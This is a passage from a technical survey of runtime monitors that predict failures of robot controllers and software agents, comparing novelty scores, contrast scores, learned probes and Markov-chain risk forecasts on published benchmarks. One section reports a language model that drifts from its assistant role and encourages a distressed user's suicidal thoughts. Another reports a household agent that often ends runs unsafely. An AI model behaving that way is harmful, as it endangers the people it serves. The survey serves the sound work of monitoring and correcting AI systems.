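| Score | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of correct alarms, as a share of the time limit |
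|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 9% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 35% |
| Random network distillation on actions | 43% | 20% | 0.62 | 34% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 42% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 18% |
| FIPER's action entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER, both together | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |

Novelty alone caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the successes. Action entropy alone did better, so watching what the controller plans to do accounts for much of FIPER's advantage. All these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and threshold type by its results on the same tasks. FIPER's guarantee on false alarms also doesn't cover its best threshold type. With a threshold type that the guarantee does cover, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.78 and only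 16% of successes raised an alarm, but FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised its alarms later, at 47% of the time limit.

A false-positive rate of 35% would be unworkable on a reliable robot. If 1% of runs failed, about one alarm in 39 would be real. The false-positive rate should be lower in ordinary use, because about 70% of the test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested similar scores on a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. On average, logpZO classified 89.3% of runs correctly, a nearest-neighbour score 66.4% and a version of PCA-kmeans 48.6%. Their own score, the uncertainty of a model that forecasts the robot's next camera images and joint readings, reached 92.0%. The test set had only 16 runs, nine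 of them failures, so one run changes accuracy by about six percentage points. Their score's lead over logpZO is smaller than that and means little, but its lead over PCA-kmeans is much larger.

### Harmless novelty

Changed conditions can push the score over the threshold in many successful runs. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds under normal conditions and then gave the real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some methods flagged nearly every successful run. Setting the threshold with successful runs from the changed conditions helped, but this requires knowing about the change in advance. Xu and colleagues also note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. If so, some of the alarms counted as false were correct, and the runs were mislabelled.

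Harmless novelty becomes more common as controllers get better at handling new situations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) tested novelty scores mainly on controllers trained on large and varied datasets. The tests included new camera angles, different layouts and unfamiliar objects, such as fruit in the background. Only 58% of successful runs finished without an alarm under logpZO, and 54% under FIPER's novelty score.

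The paper's alternative, which also used no failure data, raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs. It trains two copies of the controller on the same data in different random orders and measures how much their planned next actions differ. An unfamiliar bowl of fruit raises a novelty score, but it doesn't increase this difference if neither copy reacts to it. The method's balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. It requires a second copy of the controller and, in tests on a real robot, added 89 milliseconds of computation each time the controller planned its actions.

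Rare but normal behaviour can also raise the score. The data-centre robot sometimes broke off an attempt to grab a cable and tried again, which was not a failure. Ward and colleagues found that their score usually rose during these attempts, probably because the training data contained few of them.

### Familiar states in which the system fails

A novelty score stays low in a dense failure region, like the one around the glasses in the earlier example, and using only successful runs as reference data barely changes this. Removing all states from failed runs leaves 180 of the 300 states around the glasses and 686 of the 700 around the china cups. The share around the glasses falls from 30% to 21%, which raises the negative log-likelihood there by about 0.37. This is less than the 0.5 increase from the centre of a Gaussian to a Mahalanobis distance of 1, where successes are still plentiful.

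A score can also return to normal after a failure. In one of the data-centre runs, the score rose sharply shortly before the robot dropped the cable it was trying to unplug. Once the cable was out of view, the score fell back to its usual level, because a robot with empty grippers looks much like one that has yet to pick up a cable. A monitor should therefore keep an alarm active until someone has dealt with it.

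The cause of a failure can be invisible at first, as with the slippery glass described earlier. For a few of the pretzel runs, Römer and colleagues twisted the rope around its own axis. The rope looked normal in the first images and sprang back towards its old shape only after the robot had laid down one end.

### Foreign data with high likelihood

Deep generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data, can assign higher likelihoods to foreign inputs than to familiar ones, although researchers once expected the reverse. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this for several pairs of image collections in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension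 on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 on the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model behaved like Glow. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) lists several papers that reported the problem around that time, and warns that fitting the training data better does not guarantee better detection of foreign data.

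Nalisnick and colleagues at first suspected the volume term, which was much higher for the house numbers, but the problem remained when they trained flows whose volume term was the same for every image. After analyzing these flows, they attributed the problem to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes from this analysis that the problem may be fundamental. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes it as particularly likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

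The worked example shows how low variance can produce the effect. Its successes have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 and an average score of 2.84. Foreign data packed tightly around (0, 0) would score 1.84 and so look more normal than the successes. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data with 128 coordinates, a typical success lies at a distance of about 11 and scores 64 points above the centre, where successes almost never occur. Xu and colleagues, like most monitor designers, raise alarms only for high scores. This rule never flags a state at the centre of a Gaussian, but an additional alarm for unusually low scores would flag it.

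It is unclear how much this affects current robot monitors, because they usually score embeddings instead of raw pixels, and logpZO has no volume term. Ward and colleagues cite earlier work in which flows mostly captured relations between neighbouring pixels rather than the meaning of the image. Using embeddings should reduce this weakness.

### Directions lost in the projection

PCA keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most, whether or not they are related to failure. In the earlier example, the gripper opening and the object width have a correlation of 0.9. The direction in which both rise together accounts for 95% of the variance, so a builder might keep only that one. The state (1, −1), in which the gripper is wide open around a narrow object and the robot is about to drop it, then projects onto the exact centre of the data. It gets the lowest possible novelty score,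 even though its Mahalanobis distance is 4.47 when both directions are kept.

A builder can guard against this by also scoring the part of the vector that the projection removes. In the example, the removed part of (1, −1) has length 1.41, and the removed parts of the successes have a standard deviation of 0.32. The ratio is 4.47, so this second score recovers everything the projection lost.

The experiments do not show how often the projection causes missed failures. PCA-kmeans did badly in most of the robot comparisons, but it also replaces the reference data with a few cluster centres, and its main fault in the table above was too many alarms. Advani and colleagues also used PCA, and their novelty scores still ranked failures better than chance. A learned score can also underuse useful information without PCA. Xu and colleagues noticed that theirs sometimes relied more on simple facts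 about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

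## Measuring closeness to past failures

A team that has recorded some failures can use them as a second set of reference data. For each new state z, the monitor measures the distance to the recorded successes and the distance to the recorded failures. The contrast score is the difference:

s(z) = d(z, successes) − d(z, failures).

A high score means that the state is far from the successes and close to the failures. *SAFE* compares several versions, which differ in the distance d:

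- The Mahalanobis version fits one Gaussian to the steps of successful runs and another to the steps of failed runs. It measures the distance to each centre with that Gaussian's own covariance.
- The nearest-neighbour version takes the average distance to the k closest stored states in each set.
- The PCA-k-means version clusters each set separately and takes the distance to the nearest cluster centre in each.

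Suppose a robot arm's monitor uses the nearest-neighbour version with k = 1 and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. Here are three invented states:

| State | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds a glass by the rim, as in many failed runs | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Alarm |
| The tablecloth is new, and the arm works normally | 6 | 9 | −3 | No alarm |
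| A cable has caught on the arm for the first time | 8 | 9 | −1 | No alarm, and the run fails |

A novelty score based only on distance to the successes, with a threshold of 5, would flag the tablecloth and the cable but miss the glass. The contrast score correctly flags the glass and not the tablecloth, but it misses the cable. The cable's score of −1 means only that its nearest success is slightly closer than its nearest failure, and both are too far away to be informative.

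A builder can use both scores, for example by raising an alarm if the contrast score is above 0 or the distance to the successes is above 7. This rule classifies all three states correctly. In a real system, harmless and harmful new states may be equally far from the successes, so no distance threshold could separate them.

Zero is also a poor default threshold for the nearest-neighbour version, because the score depends on how many records each set contains. If successes and failures are spread the same way across two dimensions but the archive holds 100 times as many failures, the nearest failure will be about ten times closer on average than the nearest success. An archive that keeps every failed run but only a small sample of successful ones can easily have this bias. The effect is weaker in higher dimensions, but setting the threshold on held-out runs is still safer.

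### How a new task can hide a familiar mistake

A distance counts every difference between two states, including those unrelated to failure. Suppose a latent representation has two numbers. The first separates successes, centred at (0, 0), from failures, centred at (2, 0). The second describes the scene and is close to 0 in all the records. A state at (2, 0) is 2 from the centre of the successes and 0 from the centre of the failures, so its score, the first distance minus the second, is +2.

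Now the robot makes the same mistake in a new scene, where the second number is 20. The state (2, 20) is 20.10 from the successes and 20 from the failures, so its score is only +0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would detect the mistake in the old scene but not in the new one.

Squaring the distances solves the problem in this example, since 404 − 400 and 4 − 0 are both 4. For two centres μₛ and μ_f,

‖z − μₛ‖² − ‖z − μ_f‖² = 2 z·(μ_f − μₛ) + ‖μₛ‖² − ‖μ_f‖²,

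so the result depends only on the position of z along the line between the centres. This no longer holds if the monitor gives each group its own covariance. Suppose all standard deviations are 1, except that the failures have a standard deviation of 2 in the second number. The state (0, 20), in which nothing is wrong, then has a Mahalanobis distance of 20 from the successes and 10.2 from the failures. It scores +9.8 simply because the failures were more varied.

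### Learning which directions matter

A probe can learn from labelled runs which directions in the latent representation are related to failure. If its training data include many scenes, it can also learn to ignore directions that only describe the scene.

*SAFE* proposes two such probes for vision-language-action models, the robot controllers described earlier. Both read the controller's final layer just before it produces an action. SAFE-MLP passes each step's vector eₜ through a small network g, squeezes the result to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the values:

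sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training pushes this sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The sum never falls during a run, even if the robot recovers from a bad moment. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and its score can fall again.

*SAFE* tested probes and distances in simulation on four combinations of controller and benchmark. On familiar tasks, they performed almost equally, with an average AUROC of 0.814 for SAFE-MLP and 0.813 for the best contrast score, a nearest-neighbour version. On tasks held out of training, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.780, the nearest-neighbour version 0.739 and the Mahalanobis version 0.675. With the controller π0, however, the Mahalanobis score ranked failures on new tasks slightly better than either probe.

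VLA-TuG, the probe by Podolinsky and colleagues, also has a recurrent network, with 256 units. At each step it takes in 2,048 numbers for each of the robot's two cameras and another 2,048 for the written instruction. Three small networks use the recurrent network's memory. One outputs the failure score, one predicts the failure mode, and one learns to match a short description of what the robot is doing. The probe has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the controller's size, and trains in seven seconds.

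The main difference from SAFE is that the training labels for a failed run cover only the steps up to the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues compared how well the four labelling methods described earlier gave early warnings on LIBERO-X. The table shows the share of failures caught at or before their onset, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%.

| Steps of a failed run labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
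|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset; later steps left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| All steps | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset; later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the onset and everything after it | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

In a new combination, the robot might apply a familiar movement to a familiar object that it had not handled that way in the training runs. A new skill is one that did not appear in those runs at all.

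The poor results in the last row fit the stated reason for leaving out later steps, which is that they show a failed scene rather than what leads to one. That reason does not explain the third row, where the probe also never trained on later steps but still did much worse on new skills. That version labels the early part of a failed run as success, so its worse results suggest that the early steps probably contain useful signs of trouble. Those steps may also just show that a task is difficult. On LIBERO-10, an easier benchmark, the choice of labels mattered less, and with the controller π0.5 the differences were within the variation between test splits.

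### Distances and probes on unfamiliar tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues tested VLA-TuG against contrast scores and other monitors on 3,180 simulated runs, 1,537 of which failed, and on 399 runs of a real robot arm. All the methods in the next table use the same vectors. The measure is again the average share of failures caught in time. Alarms raised on randomly chosen runs would score at most 20, because they would flag failed runs no more often than successful ones, and some would come too late.

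| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New combinations | New skills | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.5 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| PCA-k-means | 37.8 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 62.5 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 56.8 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |

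The first column comes from the same test as the new skills, but covers new attempts at tasks from the training set. The Mahalanobis score was the best method on these tasks, but it fell from 71.2 to 15.9, no better than random alarms, when the robot needed an unfamiliar skill. VLA-TuG fell from 67.8 to 39.0. A team that tested only on familiar tasks would therefore have chosen the Mahalanobis score and discovered only after deployment that it was useless on new skills.

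VLA-TuG still missed most failures on new skills, and other methods beat it in some tests. Both versions of SAFE scored slightly higher on new tasks in LIBERO-X. On LIBERO-10, SAFE-LSTM beat VLA-TuG by 51.2 to 47.4 on new tasks with the controller GR00T, and the Mahalanobis score beat it by 85.7 to 75.1 on familiar tasks with π0.5. VLA-TuG's lead of 0.7 points on the real robot means little, since results there varied by more than ten points between splits. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one second later, SAFE-LSTM overtook it. VLA-TuG's lead on new skills is more reliable, but scores still varied across the eight held-out skills, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for the runner-up, SAFE-LSTM.

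The two extra networks did not clearly improve detection. The score on new skills was 39.0 with them and 43.6 without them. They do let the monitor identify which kind of past failure the current run resembles, but not reliably. On new skills, the probe's top-ranked class at the first alarm was correct 20% of the time, averaged over the classes, compared with 14% for guessing. The correct class was among its top three 56% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. On new tasks with the real robot, its top-ranked class was barely more accurate than a guess.

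VLA-TuG needs 26.5 megabytes of memory and takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics card, or 0.94 on an ordinary processor. The Mahalanobis score needs 302 megabytes, because it stores two matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 numbers, and takes 0.41 milliseconds on the graphics card and 5.4 on the processor. The nearest-neighbour score stores every training step, so it used about 3 gigabytes and took 13 milliseconds on the graphics card and 369 on the processor. The processor was just fast enough for the simulation, where the controller made a decision every 400 milliseconds, but would be too slow for the real robot, which made one every 120 milliseconds.

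### Finding the bad steps without onset labels

VLA-TuG requires an onset for every failed run in its training data. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a probe with only the outcome of each run. Their first training rule compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

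With a margin m of 1, a failed run whose score peaks at 0.7 and a successful run whose score peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the failed run's peak score and lowering the successful run's. This doesn't require knowing when the failure occurred, and it leaves the scores of ordinary steps in the failed run alone.

After a warm-up period, a second rule treats the sharpest rise in the score as the presumed onset and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. On LIBERO-10, the presumed onset came an average of 42% of the way through the run with the controller OpenVLA and 47% with π0. Onsets marked by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, averaged 40% and 48%, respectively. Averages can be similar even when single runs have large errors, but training with GPT-5.2's onsets gave similar detection results overall.

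On new tasks with OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 83% for Park and colleagues' probe, 78% for SAFE-MLP, 64% for a nearest-neighbour contrast score and 51%, close to chance, for the Mahalanobis version. The Mahalanobis version had reached 67% on familiar tasks. These results support the finding that distances transfer poorly to new tasks. VLABench, another simulated benchmark, was an exception. There, the nearest-neighbour score reached 70% on new tasks and Park and colleagues' probe reached 71%.

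The two papers seem to disagree about whether to label the normal steps before a mistake as failure, but they measured different things. Park and colleagues object to labelling those steps as failure, and their probe's balanced accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than that of a probe trained with every step of a failed run labelled that way. Balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in a failed run, so a probe can do well by recognising a mistake that has already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues got their best results by labelling the early steps as failure, but they counted only alarms up to the onset, which makes the steps before it more valuable. Neither paper tests the two probes against each other.

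On failed runs, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked onset of failure on average, by 2% to 8% of the run's length. SAFE-MLP's alarms came 27% of the run's length after the onset on new tasks with OpenVLA, probably because its running sum takes time to build up. Park and colleagues also used their probe to choose among several actions that π0 proposed, always taking the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%, so the score contained some information about what would happen next.

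### Maps in two dimensions

Papers on failure detection often include a map in which each dot is one step of a run and the colour shows whether the run failed. In *SAFE*'s map of features from the controller π0-FAST, steps from failed runs of different tasks gather in the same area, called the failure zone. In one run, the dots stay outside the zone while the robot works normally and enter it after the robot drops a pot. This shows that the controller's features change when something goes wrong, but in this run the change came too late to warn of the drop.

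The map was made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a state xᵢ, the probability of picking xⱼ as a neighbour is proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

It then arranges the dots on paper so that the probabilities there are similar. The method sets the width σᵢ separately for each state so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore end up the same size on the map, which removes the differences in density that a novelty score relies on. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. UMAP, a similar method, also concentrates on neighbours and has the same weaknesses.

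Some distortion is unavoidable when states are plotted on paper. In three dimensions, four states can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of a triangular pyramid, but four dots on a flat sheet cannot. If the dots form a square, for example, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides.

An alarm threshold should therefore use distances or scores from the original space. The usual form of t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new state, so a live monitor would have to redraw the map, and the old dots could move. Podolinsky and colleagues drew their maps with PCA, whose axes stay fixed after fitting. PCA can only shrink distances, so states whose dots are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the original space, but states whose dots overlap may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out.

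The colouring of a t-SNE map can also mislead. Park and colleagues coloured the same map in two ways. The success and failure groups overlapped heavily when they coloured every step of a failed run as failure, but looked much more separate when they coloured the steps before the onset of failure as success. On such a map, the steps before a mistake look much like steps from good runs, though a probe that uses the full vector may still be able to distinguish them.

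Maps are still useful for inspection. A builder can click on a strange cluster and find that all its dots come from one camera, or that someone mislabelled a group of runs.

### Directions in a language model's behaviour

For language models, researchers have looked for single directions in the latent representation that correspond to a kind of behaviour. One technique, persona vectors, starts from a written description of a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector is the mean internal activation for responses that show the trait minus the mean for responses that do not. The book lists monitoring as one use of these vectors. A monitor can project each new activation onto the vector and check whether the result rises. Apart from scale and a constant, this projection is the squared contrast score from the toy example, with the trait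 in place of failure.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that shows how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built the axis in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per character. This gave 1,200 answers for each.
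2. A language model judged how fully each answer played the part, and they discarded the ones that did not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one or two vectors for each character.
4. They subtracted the mean of the fully played characters from the mean activation of the model behaving normally.

The resulting axis lies close to the first principal component of the character vectors, the direction in which the characters differ most. The normal assistant is near one end of that component, close to the consultant and the reviewer, and characters like the ghost and the bard are at the other end. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to claim other identities. This is evidence that the axis affects behaviour and doesn't just reflect the topic.

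To serve as a warning, the movement must also come before the bad output. In one conversation from Lu and colleagues, a simulated user in emotional distress talks to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's activations move away from the assistant end of the axis over successive turns, and it eventually encourages the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced the problem. The movement came first in this case, but one conversation is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate or a typical lead time. The paper also claims more broadly that deviations along the axis predict "persona drift", in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is unusual for it.

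Position on the axis is closer to a novelty score in one chosen direction than to a failure score, because none of the four steps uses examples of failure. A model that plays a pirate at a user's request has moved away from the assistant without doing anything wrong. Ordinary coding and how-to questions kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away. An alarm on this axis could therefore flag many conversations in which a distressed user is getting good support. To find out how many, an operator would have to label a sample of conversations with distressed users as harmful or harmless and compare the two groups' positions on the axis.

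## Predicting where a run is heading

Forecasting how a run will end requires an estimate of how runs usually continue from their present state. The simplest way to get one is to sort the steps of recorded runs into a few states and count how often each state follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

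Suppose a software agent is either in a normal state, where it makes progress, or in a looping state, where it repeats earlier actions. A run ends when the agent finishes the task or fails. The records give these probabilities for the next step:

| Current state | Normal | Looping | Finished | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Looping | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Let Fₖ(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It follows from the probabilities for k − 1 steps:

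Fₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × Fₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. F is always 1 for a failed run and 0 for a finished one. For the other two states it starts at 0 and grows with the number of steps:

| Steps ahead | From normal | From looping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 30% |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.6% | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 35.6% |

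The probability of eventual failure no longer changes from one step to the next. If n is this probability from the normal state and l is the probability from the looping state, then n = 0.8n + 0.1l and l = 0.3n + 0.5l + 0.2. The solution is n = 28.6% and l = 57.1%.

An alarm on entering the looping state would catch every failure in this example, on average five steps early, because runs fail only from that state. It would also go off in 30% of the successful runs, since agents often recover from a loop. With an alarm threshold of 50%, looping would trigger an alarm if the monitor estimates the probability of eventual failure, but not if it estimates the probability of failure within three steps.

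### States written by an expert

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to household agents and self-driving cars. An expert first writes a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety. For an agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, they might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each possible combination of true and false is one state, so three statements give at most eight states. This step, called state abstraction, discards everything else about the situation.

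ProbGuard then counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. Probabilities estimated directly from these counts are unreliable when the counts are small. Suppose the records of the software agent contain only ten steps from the looping state, with three returns to normal, seven further loops and no failures. The estimated probability of failure would be zero, and the monitor would never give a warning. Yet even if the true probability were 20% per step, a sample of ten steps would contain no failures about 11% of the time.

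ProbGuard's remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number α, here 1, to the count of every transition that is possible in principle:

P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from state sᵢ to state sⱼ, nᵢ is the total number of recorded transitions from sᵢ, and kᵢ is the number of states that can directly follow sᵢ. The estimated failure probability in the example becomes (0 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 7.7%. This is still too low, but it allows for a failure that the records do not contain. Impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision, keep a probability of zero.

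The chain also ignores how the run reached its current state. An agent that has looped for 50 steps gets the same 57.1% risk as one that has just started looping, although the first agent may be much less likely to recover. A builder can put some history into the state, for example by separating short loops from long ones. ProbGuard does this for traffic rules with a deadline, such as by including a countdown in the state when a car must start within 10 seconds of a green light. Each addition spreads the same records over more states, which makes the estimated probabilities less reliable.

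Wang and colleagues tested the driving version in a simulator. ProbGuard raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold gives earlier alarms. The table shows the average warning times in two collision scenarios and the false-positive rate on separate runs without violations.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Warning before collision, left turn | Warning before collision, other scenario |
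|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s |

The paper's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also flagged every safe run. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, warnings in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Only some of these would give a driver time to react.

The household agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ended 40.6% of its runs unsafely and completed the other 59.4%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at any state with less than a 90% chance of staying safe, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. The other 87% of runs were safe but incomplete. ProbGuard worked better when it instead added a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent change its plan, which left 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% complete.

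These results are based on 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping the error in the driving model's predicted probability below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. That guarantee covers only errors from limited data, so if the expert leaves out a statement that matters, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

### States learned from outcomes

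Writing such statements is feasible for stoves and traffic lights, where the danger is known in advance. It is much harder for an agent that edits software or books flights, because it can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, learn the states from finished runs and their outcomes instead. Their monitor estimates the risk of failure within a chosen number of steps, H, in two stages:

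1. It turns each step's action, tool result and status into a vector of weighted word frequencies, then assigns the vector to one of a small set of learned event types.
2. A recurrent network reads the sequence of events and updates the risk after each one.

The recurrent network can give the same event a different risk depending on what came before it, which the simple chain could not do. A person can't easily inspect its memory, however, so Huang and colleagues also build a deterministic automaton from the same events. This is a map of states in which each event leads to exactly one next state. They start with a tree of all recorded event sequences and merge two branches when their observed failure rates, r₁ and r₂, are close enough:

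|r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records on the branches. With 100 records each, the allowed difference is 27 percentage points, so failure rates of 10% and 35% pass the test. With 1,000 records each, it shrinks to 9 points, and they stay apart. The method also checks whether the same next events lead to similar risks.

The evaluation covered four sets of agent tasks, including web navigation, customer service and command-line work. PrefixGuard ranked partial runs by risk better than every method it was compared with, in all 24 combinations of task set and horizon. With thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate, it flagged between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the task set. These thresholds limit false positives only on average, so the rate in a particular test can exceed 10%.

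PrefixGuard's average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, apparently as a share of the run's length, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for competing methods. These leads count back from the end of the run, but the decisive mistake may come earlier. In one 20-step customer-service run, the first alarm came at step 13. The agent had started well, but it called a tool that did not exist and repeated repairs without changing the network setting that caused the problem. Whether that alarm was early depends on which of these mistakes counts as the start of the failure.

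A longer horizon H gave earlier alarms but sometimes caught fewer failures. With H = 3, the monitor learns from the last few steps of failed runs, where the trouble is often visible. With a much larger H, it also has to treat ordinary-looking early steps as signs of failure.

A recurrent network that read the word frequencies directly did slightly better than the method using learned events, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points in average precision, so the results do not show that the events improve prediction. Memory of earlier steps helped on only two of the four task sets. The events do produce automata small enough for a person to read, averaging between 5 and 32 states, and these kept 91% of the recurrent network's average precision. Using one of them, Huang and colleagues found that 21 of 265 successful customer-service runs had broken a rule about how to use the tools, which could not be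 seen from the outcome labels alone.

### A high F1 score with almost no lift

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler abstraction, in which the state is the kind of step the agent took last. For SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported problems in software, this gives 25 states. Nearly every new run, whether it succeeds or fails, follows transitions already recorded from earlier runs, so a monitor can infer almost nothing about the outcome from the fact that a run follows them. The useful signals are how often a run visits each state and what happens there, such as long messages or errors.

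A classifier using these features reached an AUROC of 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs. In a separate test on partial runs, a simpler classifier scored 0.66 after 10% of the run, 0.73 halfway through and 0.77 at the end. Failure is therefore partly predictable early in a run, although some of that predictability may reflect how hard the task is.

Cho and colleagues also built a live monitor from two rules, one based on how much the run cycles through the same states and the other on how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent it raised its alarms after 32% of the run on average and had an F1 score of 0.904, which sounds excellent. F1 combines the positive predictive value (PPV) and the true-positive rate (TPR):

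F1 = 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR).

Of the runs the monitor flagged, 85.9% failed (its PPV), and it flagged 95.5% of the runs that failed (its TPR). But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would give a PPV of 84.3%, a TPR of 100% and an F1 of 0.914, which is higher than the monitor's F1.

Lift is the PPV divided by the share of runs that fail. Here it is 0.859/0.843, or 1.02, so a run with an alarm was only 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random. The same figures imply a false-positive rate of about 84%. Of every 1,000 runs, 843 fail and 157 succeed. The monitor flags 805 of the failures and, with a PPV of 85.9%, raises 937 alarms in total. The other 132 alarms are on the 157 successful runs.

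The paper also reports that early stopping would save 68% of the remaining computation, but most of the saving comes from stopping nearly every run, including five out of six of those that would have succeeded. If the monitor had the same error rates on an agent that fails in 1% of its runs, only one alarm in 88 would be correct.

A stricter rule, which raised an alarm only when the cycle rate exceeded 0.917, increased the PPV to 95.6% and reduced the false-positive rate to about 10%. It caught only 39% of the failures, and its alarms came 63% of the way through the run on average. Its F1 was only 0.553, but it would be far more useful to someone who wants to avoid stopping good runs. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the two-rule monitor had an F1 of 0.776, lower than on SWE-agent, and a lift of 1.27, which was higher.

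Rules that treat loops as a sign of failure may not carry over to other agents. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful runs. But on WebArena, a set of web-navigation tasks, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 times compared with 6.4). Cho and colleagues suggest that returning to earlier pages is part of productive exploration in those tasks.

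They also tested ProbGuard's method on five sets of agent runs, where its average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own features. They had no hand-written safety statements for these tasks, so they used the agent's actions as states and learned from the data which actions to treat as unsafe. Their own features also included message lengths and error rates. The comparison shows that a chain of actions alone is a weak predictor, but it gives little evidence of how well ProbGuard would work with well-chosen states.

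### Early warnings from uncertainty

A language model's uncertainty might predict failure before its actions show any sign of it. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its uncertainty score flags most failures in the first fifth of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early uncertainty predicts failure poorly. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two papers studied different tasks and measured different things.

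TRACER monitors an agent that helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. At every step it takes the highest of four numbers, with weights on the last three:

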